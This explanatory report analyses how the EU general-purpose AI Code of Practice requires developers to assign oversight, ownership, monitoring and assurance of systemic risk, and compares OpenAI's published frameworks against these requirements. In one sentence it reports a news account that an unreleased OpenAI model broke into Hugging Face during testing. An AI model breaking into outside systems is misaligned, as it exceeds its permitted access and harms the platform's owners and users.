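# How AI developers assign responsibility for systemic risk under the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

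## The legal duty, the Code and the documents that record who is responsible

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the most advanced of these models. In Commitment 8 of that chapter, companies agree to decide and record who oversees, manages, monitors and audits the risk of large-scale harm from their models.

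The commitment is about two pages long, and its meaning is not always obvious. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to read it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Most of the report deals with Measure 8.1, which is about defining roles, because that measure needs the most clarification.

### Which models carry the duty

The AI Act places its obligations on the provider, the legal entity that puts a model on the EU market. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, as the outline in *EU AI Act* and the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* set out:

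- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these four duties mentions a committee, an executive or an auditor. The Code translates Article 55 into roles within a company. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues gives Article 55(1) and recital 114 of the Act as the legal basis for Commitment 8. The reasoning behind the commitment is that a company will not reliably assess and mitigate a risk if nobody there has the job of doing so.

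The Act defines "systemic risk" narrowly, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

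Article 51, which activeMind.legal reproduces, sets out two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps on a computer) in total. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

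A model below the threshold can still qualify on its capabilities or by decision. The threshold is also meant to change over time, and the Commission can amend it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the systemic-risk class as the most advanced models "at that point in time", which then came from a handful of companies. The capability and decision routes remain after the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* quotes them from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

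### What a signature does

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission announcement in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory, meaning a provider that has signed some or all of the Code's chapters, can expect less administrative burden and more legal certainty than a provider that proves compliance another way.

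Following a code of practice has limited legal effect. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted for the purpose) appears. Unlike a code, a harmonised standard gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity, so far as it covers the duty in question. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes this point and adds that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. The original wording of Article 56, which ai-act-law.eu still carries, also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect".

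The stated objectives of the Code's safety chapter include the caveat that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The enforceable duty is in Article 55, and signatories have chosen the Code as their way of showing that they meet it. This largely reconciles two descriptions of the Code's legal force. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law-firm memo, describes it as creating no legally binding obligations, while *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes it as binding on its signatories. On this reading, a signatory that leaves its audit role vacant has broken a commitment, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, would still have to determine whether the company is assessing and mitigating systemic risk as the Act requires. The vacancy would be evidence that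 it is not, possibly strong evidence, but it would not be conclusive.

### Who has signed

The Commission named the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Ten days later Malta's data protection authority, in IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), pointed its readers to the full list as it then stood. The European Commission has kept revising that list, and its current version, which carries no date, is shorter:

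| What they signed | Signatories on the Commission's current list |
|---|---|
| The whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; also AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
| The safety and security chapter only | xAI |

Meta has not signed the Code. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright, the chapters it did not sign.

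Commitment 8 may have no practical effect on a company named in the first row, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Many of these firms are small, and the list does not mark which signatories provide such models.

### From when

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk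 additional questions about Article 55.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The extra time probably helps little with Commitment 8 if a company has released a newer model in the meantime, because responsibility for systemic risk belongs to the organisation. A company that must assign that responsibility among its committees and executives for one model has largely done so for its older models too.

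### Where a company writes the allocation down

The safety chapter creates a trail of documents. Most of them go to the AI Office, and only the last is for the public.

| Document | What it can reveal about responsibility | Who can read it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.4) | How the company divides responsibility for systemic risk | AI Office, unredacted | Final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model; to the AI Office within five business days of approval |
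| Framework assessment (1.3) | Whether the arrangement is adequate and whether the company kept to it | The company; the AI Office has no automatic right to a copy under Measure 1.4 | Every 12 months from the model's release, or earlier if there are grounds for doubt |
| Framework update (1.3 and 1.4) | What changed, and why | AI Office, unredacted | Without undue delay after an assessment that calls for one; to the AI Office within five business days of approval |
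| Model Report (Commitment 7) | How the company decided to go ahead with a particular model | AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | By the time the model goes on the market, with later updates |
| Retained records (10.1) | Processes and key decisions | AI Office, on request | Continuously up to date |
| Published summary (10.2) | Whatever the company leaves in | Anyone | No fixed date, and only where necessary |

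The central document is the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), in which a signatory describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The Framework must include "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated". This wording does not require the names of individuals, so a company could meet it by listing job titles and committees.

If a signatory makes its head of research responsible for managing systemic risk and asks a board committee to oversee that work, it must record both assignments in its Framework. It must also explain there how it will determine that an update to the Framework is "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The AI Office can therefore learn who has the final say over the company's risk rules, whether that is the board, the chief executive or an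 internal safety group. The definition also means that the five-day period for delivery starts with the company's own approval, so a slow internal process delays what the AI Office sees. For a new Framework, though, the two deadlines before release limit the delay.

If the head of research leaves and the post stays empty for months, nobody is managing the risk in the way the Framework describes. The annual Framework assessment should reveal this, because it must cover every time the company did not follow its Framework, explain why, and include a plan to fix the problem if it could recur. The company must also consider whether its arrangements will still suit the models it expects to build over the next 12 months. It need not wait a year to reassess the Framework if a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in its models gives it reason to doubt it.

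The assessment would reveal more than any other document about whether an allocation works in practice, but it is also the document whose readership is least certain. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the Framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment. If the company rewrites its Framework as a result of the assessment, the AI Office will receive the new version with a changelog that describes how and why the text changed. If the company concludes that no rewrite is needed, the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment to learn anything.

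The Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) covers a single model, or occasionally several closely connected ones, and mainly justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 is the part relevant to responsibility. Under it, the signatory describes how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced the decision. The AI Office can use this description to see how a decision was actually made, which can differ from what the Framework sets out about who is supposed to decide.

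A company acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version, including its reasons for proceeding, without delay. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

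A signatory also keeps records in case the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 has two lists. The first is technical and covers the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The company must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. The second list covers the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in the company's handling of systemic risk, which would include records of who decided what. The ten-year rule comes directly after the first list and does not appear again for the second, so how long a company must keep records of its decisions is open to argument. The company may also leave such records scattered across its files and compile them only on request.

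### What an outsider can read

The public sees little of signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken a safety or security measure. A signatory need not publish a Framework summary if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model already shown to be safe.

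Published Model Reports must include at least high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but the drafters set no such minimum for published Frameworks. A company could reasonably argue that an organisation chart, unlike test results, does not help outsiders guard against a risk, and then omit the whole passage on responsibility. Outsiders cannot ordinarily get the omitted passage from the AI Office either, because Article 55(3) places what providers hand over, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules (*Article 55*).

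Suppose a company's public framework describes a safety committee and a responsible executive in some detail but doesn't mention audit. The full Framework may give that job to the internal audit department, in a paragraph the company cut before publication, or nobody may have the job. Readers of the public text can't tell which is true, but the AI Office can quickly check the unredacted version. The public framework may also describe an arrangement that the company has already replaced, because the AI Office receives an update within days of its approval but there is no deadline for updating the public version.

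If a company has published at length about its other roles but omits one from every document, that role is more likely to be missing in practice, especially if the company would gain by advertising it. This is still weak evidence. Published statements are stronger evidence because they commit the company to a description that the AI Office can compare with the confidential one. However, even a clear statement that a committee oversees systemic risk does not show how often the committee meets or whether it has ever stopped anything.

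## The four responsibilities a developer must assign

Measure 8.1 starts from four jobs that someone in the company has to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, lists them:

- systemic risk oversight, which means overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk
- systemic risk ownership, which means managing the risks themselves, along with the assessment and mitigation work and the response to serious incidents
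- systemic risk support and monitoring, which means helping with that work and checking it
- systemic risk assurance, which means telling the overseers whether the company's risk management is adequate

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. The risk owner must respond, perhaps by adding safeguards or delaying the release. The people in support and monitoring check that the tests were sound and that the safeguards work. The overseers question the executives about the decision. Whoever provides assurance examines the whole process and tells the overseers whether it would also have caught a less obvious problem.

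The four responsibilities are a minimum. The measure introduces them with the word "includes", and under the chapter's glossary, a developer may add to any list introduced this way but not shorten it.

### The levels of the company

The signatory has to spread these jobs across five levels of its organisation:

1. the management body in its supervisory function, meaning those who oversee and challenge management (non-executive directors or a supervisory board, for example), or another suitable independent body
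2. the management body in its executive function, meaning the senior executives who run the company
3. the relevant operational teams
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, if available
5. external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors, if available

The long names for the top two levels let the same rule apply both to companies with separate supervisory and management boards and to companies with a single board of directors.

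The words "if available" mean that a company does not break the measure merely by having no internal audit department. Somebody inside the company must still provide assurance, because the definition covers "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance". The company can choose who provides it, and can do without an outside auditor if one would not be appropriate.

Beyond this, the allocation only has to suit the company's governance structure and complexity. At this stage, the measure does not prohibit giving two of the jobs to one person. This gives companies a lot of freedom but leaves them unsure whether the AI Office will agree that their arrangements are suitable.

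### The four conditions for the presumption

A company can remove most of that doubt by meeting four conditions, one for each responsibility. If it meets all four, as appropriate for the systemic risks of its models, it is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. Three of the conditions are easier for small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps (the EU's category for companies just above that size).

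| Responsibility | Who must hold it | Who cannot hold it | What smaller companies may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | In effect, the company's own executives | Give it primarily to one member of the supervisory body |
| Ownership | Suitable executives who also run research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk, with operational managers under them | An executive who runs no such business | No easier version |
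| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer | Anyone also responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk | Give the task to at least one executive, with no stated ban on a second role |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee, supported by internal audit or an equivalent | No express exclusion | Have the supervisory body periodically assess the company's risk management itself |

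The oversight condition calls for a specific committee, so leaving oversight to the full board is risky, even if the board discusses AI risk twice a year. The condition also allows "suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)", but the company's own board probably doesn't qualify, because the list of levels describes such a body as "another" one, separate from the supervisory body. How independent the other body must be is unclear. The glossary defines only "independent external" people, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the oversight condition does not use that phrase. A council of paid outside experts might therefore qualify, but a council of the company's executives almost certainly would not, since they would be overseeing themselves.

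The company must assign ownership of the risk to the executives whose own work creates it, such as the head of research or the head of product. A head of safety who runs neither research nor products cannot be the risk owner, however senior. The head of research can stop a training run and the head of product can hold back a launch, so it makes sense for them to answer for the consequences if they don't. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning between companies, giving each firm in the value chain the risk work that it has the information, capability or opportunity to do. Within the company, the executives must then pass parts of their responsibility to the managers of particular research areas or products.

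Support and monitoring is the only responsibility with an explicit ban on combining roles. The person who checks the work and conducts risk assessments must not also run the business that produces the risk. This probably excludes a chief executive, who is responsible for research and products. The person must also belong to the management body, so the head of a safety team three levels down would not qualify. The ban does not cover reporting lines, so a chief risk officer who reports to the head of research would satisfy the wording, even if the head of research sets that officer's pay and budget.

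The assurance condition gives developers more freedom over who does the work, but the results must reach the supervisory body or another suitable independent body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that the Code places the duty on the signatory and imposes no direct obligations on an external assurance provider. If an outside auditor does careless work, the signatory that relied on it has the compliance problem. The paper also distinguishes assurance from safety evaluations of a model. A laboratory hired to test a model's hacking ability is doing an evaluation, whereas assurance requires someone to check whether the company chooses the right tests, runs them in time and acts on the results.

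The assurance condition does not expressly prevent the chief risk officer from doing this job too. But the officer would then be giving the board an opinion on their own monitoring, and it is hard to see how the AI Office could accept that as meaningful assurance.

### How far the relief for smaller companies goes

The chapter's recitals justify the easier versions by differences in developers' size and capacity. Ownership probably has no easier version because even a small developer already has someone in charge of research or products.

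Under the support and monitoring condition, a smaller company must give the task to at least one individual in its executive body. The sentence that sets this requirement does not repeat the ban on running research or products, so the better reading is that a start-up's head of research may also monitor the risk. One could argue that the ban still applies because it appears just before that sentence, but then a smaller company would have to do almost the same as a large one, and the sentence would have little purpose.

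The relief for small companies merges assurance with oversight. The supervisory body can assess the risk management itself, for instance by approving the annual assessment of the company's Framework, instead of hearing from an auditor. It then relies largely on information from the executives. That may be tolerable when a few directors know the whole company well, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. Since the conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks", such a company would be unwise to assume that its size is enough to justify the simpler arrangement.

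The four conditions require a company to assign each role to a body or office-holder, but not to publish any names. A developer may therefore meet all four even if it has never publicly mentioned its chief risk officer.

### What happens when a condition fails

A company that meets all four conditions is presumed to comply with Measure 8.1. A company that misses any of them loses the presumption for the whole measure. It can still comply, but it has to show that its allocation of responsibilities is clear and suitable for its structure.

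Leaving a responsibility unassigned is more serious than assigning it in an unusual way. If the full board oversees systemic risk without a committee, the company has still assigned that responsibility and can defend its choice. But if nobody provides assurance, the company has missed the basic requirement to define all four responsibilities, so the presumption no longer matters. Even then, a breach of the Code is only evidence of a breach of the Act.

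The words "as appropriate" complicate this a little. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company might use the phrase to argue that its models don't need a full internal audit department, while the AI Office might use it to argue that a committee that meets once a year is not enough for the most dangerous models, even if it is a specific committee of the right body.

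### One allocation that passes, and one change that spoils it

Take an invented developer with 3,000 employees and a single board of directors. It writes the following into its Framework:

- The board's safety and risk committee, made up of four non-executive directors, oversees systemic risk.
- The head of research and the head of product, who both sit on the executive committee, own the risk. The head of research answers for risks during training and internal use. The head of product answers for risks after release and manages the response to serious incidents. Each of them assigns parts of the work to named managers, such as the lead for pre-training and the manager of the company's coding agent.
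- The chief risk officer, also on the executive committee, supports and monitors this work. The officer's team conducts the risk assessments and has no part in developing or selling models.
- The head of internal audit provides assurance to the safety and risk committee, with a staff of six and an outside firm for subjects such as biological weapons, where the staff lack expertise.

This meets all four conditions, assuming that the committee really does the overseeing and that the audit work is appropriate for the company's models.

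Now suppose the chief risk officer resigns and the head of research takes over the job. The support and monitoring condition fails, because the person who monitors the risk also runs the research that produces it. The presumption no longer applies, even though the other three conditions are still met. The head of research is still a proper risk owner, and the committee and the auditor are still in place.

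If the head of research has promised a model for March and the February tests look bad, the same person decides both whether the tests were good enough and whether the launch can go ahead. Giving the monitoring to a deputy of the head of research would not restore the presumption, because the deputy does not sit on the executive body. Giving it to the general counsel could restore it if the general counsel sits on the executive committee and runs no research or products. Whether a lawyer would have the staff and knowledge to do the job well is mainly a question of resources, which Measure 8.2 covers.

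The company could also leave the head of research in charge and try to defend the arrangement directly, for example by showing that outside evaluators repeat every important test and send their results straight to the board. This argument has some merit but is weak for a company of this size, which could afford a separate executive. If the company had 40 employees instead of 3,000, the head of research could probably hold both roles without losing the presumption.

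### METR's example and the earlier draft

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses the same division of labour as the invented company above, in a complete document. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and released it for anyone to use. In the version of 18 November 2025, the "Risk responsibility" section covers oversight, ownership, support and assurance, as well as resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. Incident response fits there because Measure 8.1 makes it part of the risk owner's job.

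METR's colour key separates what the Code requires in a Framework from what comes from California's frontier AI law and from optional additions. The description of responsibilities is required, but METR notes that a Framework need not discuss Model Reports.

METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code, and does not believe that it is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer should not treat it as a safe template. A template written for a hypothetical developer also cannot settle a conflict like the one between research and monitoring, which appears only when a real company decides which of its executives will fill each role.

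METR wrote the first version of its example in April 2025 from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the drafters had presented as the basis for the final round of drafting. The safety part of that draft had 16 commitments, while the final chapter has ten. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft's 16 commitments with what leading companies were already doing. When METR updated its example in August, it listed some of the differences between the two texts that had led it to make changes. None of them concerns who may hold the four responsibilities, though METR gave them only as examples.

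Two of the listed changes nevertheless affect the roles indirectly. The drafters removed adequacy assessments, so a company now judges whether its risk management is adequate mainly through the periodic Framework assessment. That assessment therefore matters more to whoever provides assurance, and to the small-company board that may approve it in place of an audit. The drafters also reduced the public transparency requirements, so outsiders can see less of how a company has divided the roles.

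### How the Commission's report reads the measure

The European Commission addressed some of this uncertainty in its October 2026 report on Commitment 8. The EU's Publications Office lists the author as the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The report interprets the text and discusses what providers should do first when they implement it.

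The report uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words (literal), the surrounding text and related law (systematic), and the purpose of the rule (teleological). It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality limits a burden to what the aim justifies, and *effet utile* favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect. The report then relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Its recommendations, based on this analysis, are implementation priorities for each of the three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

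The choice of method matters because the methods can give different answers. Take the chief risk officer who reports to the head of research. On a literal reading the arrangement passes, since the officer runs no research. On a systematic reading it looks doubtful, because Measure 8.3 gives "sufficient independence" of the staff who assess risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture. On a teleological reading it looks worse still, because the officer is there to challenge the head of research and may not dare to. The chapter's own recitals favour reading the measures in light of their purpose, so a company that relies on the literal wording here is taking a risk. (The example is an illustration of the methods, and the conclusion is not one that the abstract attributes to the report.)

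A company that skips an item on the checklist has probably not broken the Code on that ground alone. The recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, but the abstract describes a report with a research question and practical recommendations, not guidance. The company should still be ready to explain why it skipped the item, because the report comes from the same department as the officials who will question it.

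### The three lines of defence

The division of labour in Measure 8.1 closely resembles the "three lines of defence" model, which is common in finance and many other industries. About three years before the Code appeared, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explained how AI companies could adopt the model.

In the model, the first line is the managers who provide the company's products and services and manage the risks that come with them. The second line is the specialists who support those managers and challenge their work. The third line is internal audit, which gives the governing body, usually the board, an independent view of the other two. In the Code's terms, the three lines are ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Oversight belongs to the governing body, which sits above the lines.

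The Code also shares wording with Schuett's article. Schuett recommends a "cascading responsibility structure" among managers, and the Code uses the same phrase in the ownership condition. He assigns the second line to a chief risk officer and the third to a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, and the Code gives all three titles as examples. These titles are standard in corporate risk management and are weak evidence on their own, but together with the shared phrase they make it likely that the drafters worked from the same model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also judges companies on similar features, including an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board risk committee.

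The model's origins are obscure. According to Schuett, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions probably date from 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. In 2022, however, Schuett found no sign in public documents that AI developers had adopted it, whether big technology companies or smaller research labs, although the big companies did have internal audit departments.

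This left the labs with more work than the big companies. A big company could add AI specialists to an existing audit team, whereas a lab usually had to create one. The big companies had a similar advantage in risk management, although their risk teams mostly dealt with litigation, reputation and other dangers to the business itself.

### The case for the model

Schuett makes three main arguments for the model. It can reveal gaps, such as a risk that neither of two teams is handling because each believes the other is. It can expose practices that seem sound as written but don't work. And it can give the board information that does not come from the executives the board is supposed to oversee.

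The argument about the board is the most convincing of the three for systemic risk. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. If the executives want to release a model, they have a reason to present the test results favourably, and a director with no other source may never find out. An auditor who reports directly to the directors gives them another source. Schuett concludes that outside auditors should only complement internal audit, because they may lack context, companies may hesitate to show them sensitive research, and an external audit usually captures only one moment.

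He also advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, because this can dilute it. The Code, however, allows several "suitable members" of the executive body to own the risk. The invented company above divides responsibility this way, and it would need to be clear about who is in charge when a problem begins in training but appears only after release.

### Objections and missing evidence

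Schuett reviews criticisms of the model, which draw mostly on its record in finance. Managers in the first line often had more to gain from pursuing profit than from limiting risk. The specialists meant to challenge them worked too closely with the business and came to share its appetite for risk, or lacked the expertise to object. Internal auditors have a reputation in some industries for intervening too late or siding with management.

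The Code's ban on combining monitoring with research or product work deals directly with the worst conflicts of interest, though a formally separate executive can still defer to the people who bring in the money. Measures 8.2 and 8.3, on resources and risk culture, are meant to help with expertise and incentives. These provisions do little to ensure that the monitoring team gets the information it needs. The team may see only what the researchers choose to show it, and may not realise that anything is missing.

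Another criticism is that the model creates a false sense of security, because when several people are in charge, each can assume that another will act. This is awkward for the Code, because a company benefits from the presumption if it has the right roles. An AI Office official who sees a committee, a chief risk officer and an auditor in a Framework could easily conclude too early that the risk is under control.

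Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, and only limited evidence that internal audit by itself does. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. The scandals that occurred despite the model are weak evidence against it, because the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Companies may also have adopted the model by copying one another, so its popularity is only weak evidence that it works. Even strong evidence from banks might not apply to AI developers, which do far more research and whose products create a wider range of risks.

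The case for the four conditions rests on plausible reasoning and long use elsewhere. That seems enough to justify making them a default, which companies are free to decline, but it would be a poor reason to treat every other structure as a failure.

The Code's division of labour may also not match the way a company already assigns responsibility. A developer might, for example, have a safety board that both monitors risk and can block a release, and splitting the board to fit the four roles could weaken it. Measure 8.1 leaves room for such a board, because the basic duty only requires an allocation of responsibility that suits the company's structure. The company would have to show that its arrangement meets this duty, without the presumption of compliance that comes with assigning the four roles.

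## How OpenAI assigns responsibility

OpenAI publicly names a holder for only one of the four responsibilities, systemic risk oversight, which belongs to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The chief executive appears to own the risk, and an internal advisory group does much of the checking. OpenAI does not assign assurance to anyone in either of the two documents that set out its risk management.

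OpenAI published its document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU duties began to apply. It is the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. In the EU, it serves as the "publicly available summary" of the full Framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office, so a role missing from the summary may appear in the full text.

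OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on severe risks, dates from December 2023, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of the company's approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers responsibility in four short paragraphs, the last of which refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company governs deployment. Readers therefore need both documents to see who is responsible for what.

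OpenAI's rules on responsibility seem not to have changed since it published them. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded only formatting changes to the Frontier Governance Framework's web page on 10 September, though a change to the document itself might not show up there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

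*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, partly because during testing one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new version could change the roles described here.

### Two companies and two boards

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". The Frontier Governance Framework contains nothing else on their role except in its rules on updates.

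The following may propose updates to the document: the Safety Advisory Group (the internal group that reviews risky models), the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are needed. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the group's nonprofit. OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update, though the Code sets no such deadline for public summaries.

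OpenAI can present an update to the boards for oversight without asking them to approve it. It does not state publicly who approves an update or who decides whether it is material. If the legal department or the chief executive approves the text and the boards are told afterwards, the boards can object, but they did not make the decision. The AI Office should know who makes these decisions, because the full Framework has to explain how OpenAI confirms an update.

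There is also some doubt about the role of Head of Preparedness. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The update process could easily continue without a Head of Preparedness, since many others may propose changes. But if OpenAI has moved that person's other duties elsewhere, it needs to check that its full Framework still describes who performs them.

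### Who decides whether to release a model

The Safety Advisory Group is at the centre of the procedure in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a cross-functional body that makes recommendations to leadership. For a model that may have dangerous capabilities, the procedure works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the model goes through automated tests, and the results go to the group in a Capabilities Report.
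2. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. High means that the model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it could create a new kind of danger. The group can ask for deeper research first.
3. A Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI plans to limit the danger and how much risk would remain.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
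5. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, has a lot of control over the advisory group. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and chooses the chair, who settles any decision the group needs to make. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group's influence therefore depends on its expertise and on the record it leaves. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, within limits for highly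 sensitive information.

The full board is the main check on the chief executive because it can reverse decisions. Under Appendix B, the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024, reviews decisions and obtains information. Committee members who object to a decision would have to persuade the other directors to reverse it. OpenAI Ireland has no role in Appendix B, which is unsurprising because OpenAI wrote the appendix more than a year before the Frontier Governance Framework.

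The procedure may not fully cover harmful manipulation, which matters for the EU because it is one of the four systemic risks in the Frontier Governance Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI moved risks from persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, to handle them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The advisory group may still give advice on manipulation, because OpenAI refers to the group's recommendations when explaining how it justifies accepting systemic risks in general. It is unclear whether the rest of the procedure applies and, if it does not, who makes the final decision on manipulation.

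### Three responsibilities without a clear holder

The table compares OpenAI's public arrangements with the four conditions for the presumption.

| Responsibility | Apparent holder | How clearly OpenAI assigns it | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of OpenAI Ireland, with some involvement of the Safety and Security Committee | Named | Doubtful, because the holder is a whole board |
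| Ownership | The chief executive or a designated person | Implied | Probably at the top, but the managers' share is unclear |
| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group | Implied | Not on the public text, because no executive has the task |
| Assurance | Nobody | Missing | No |

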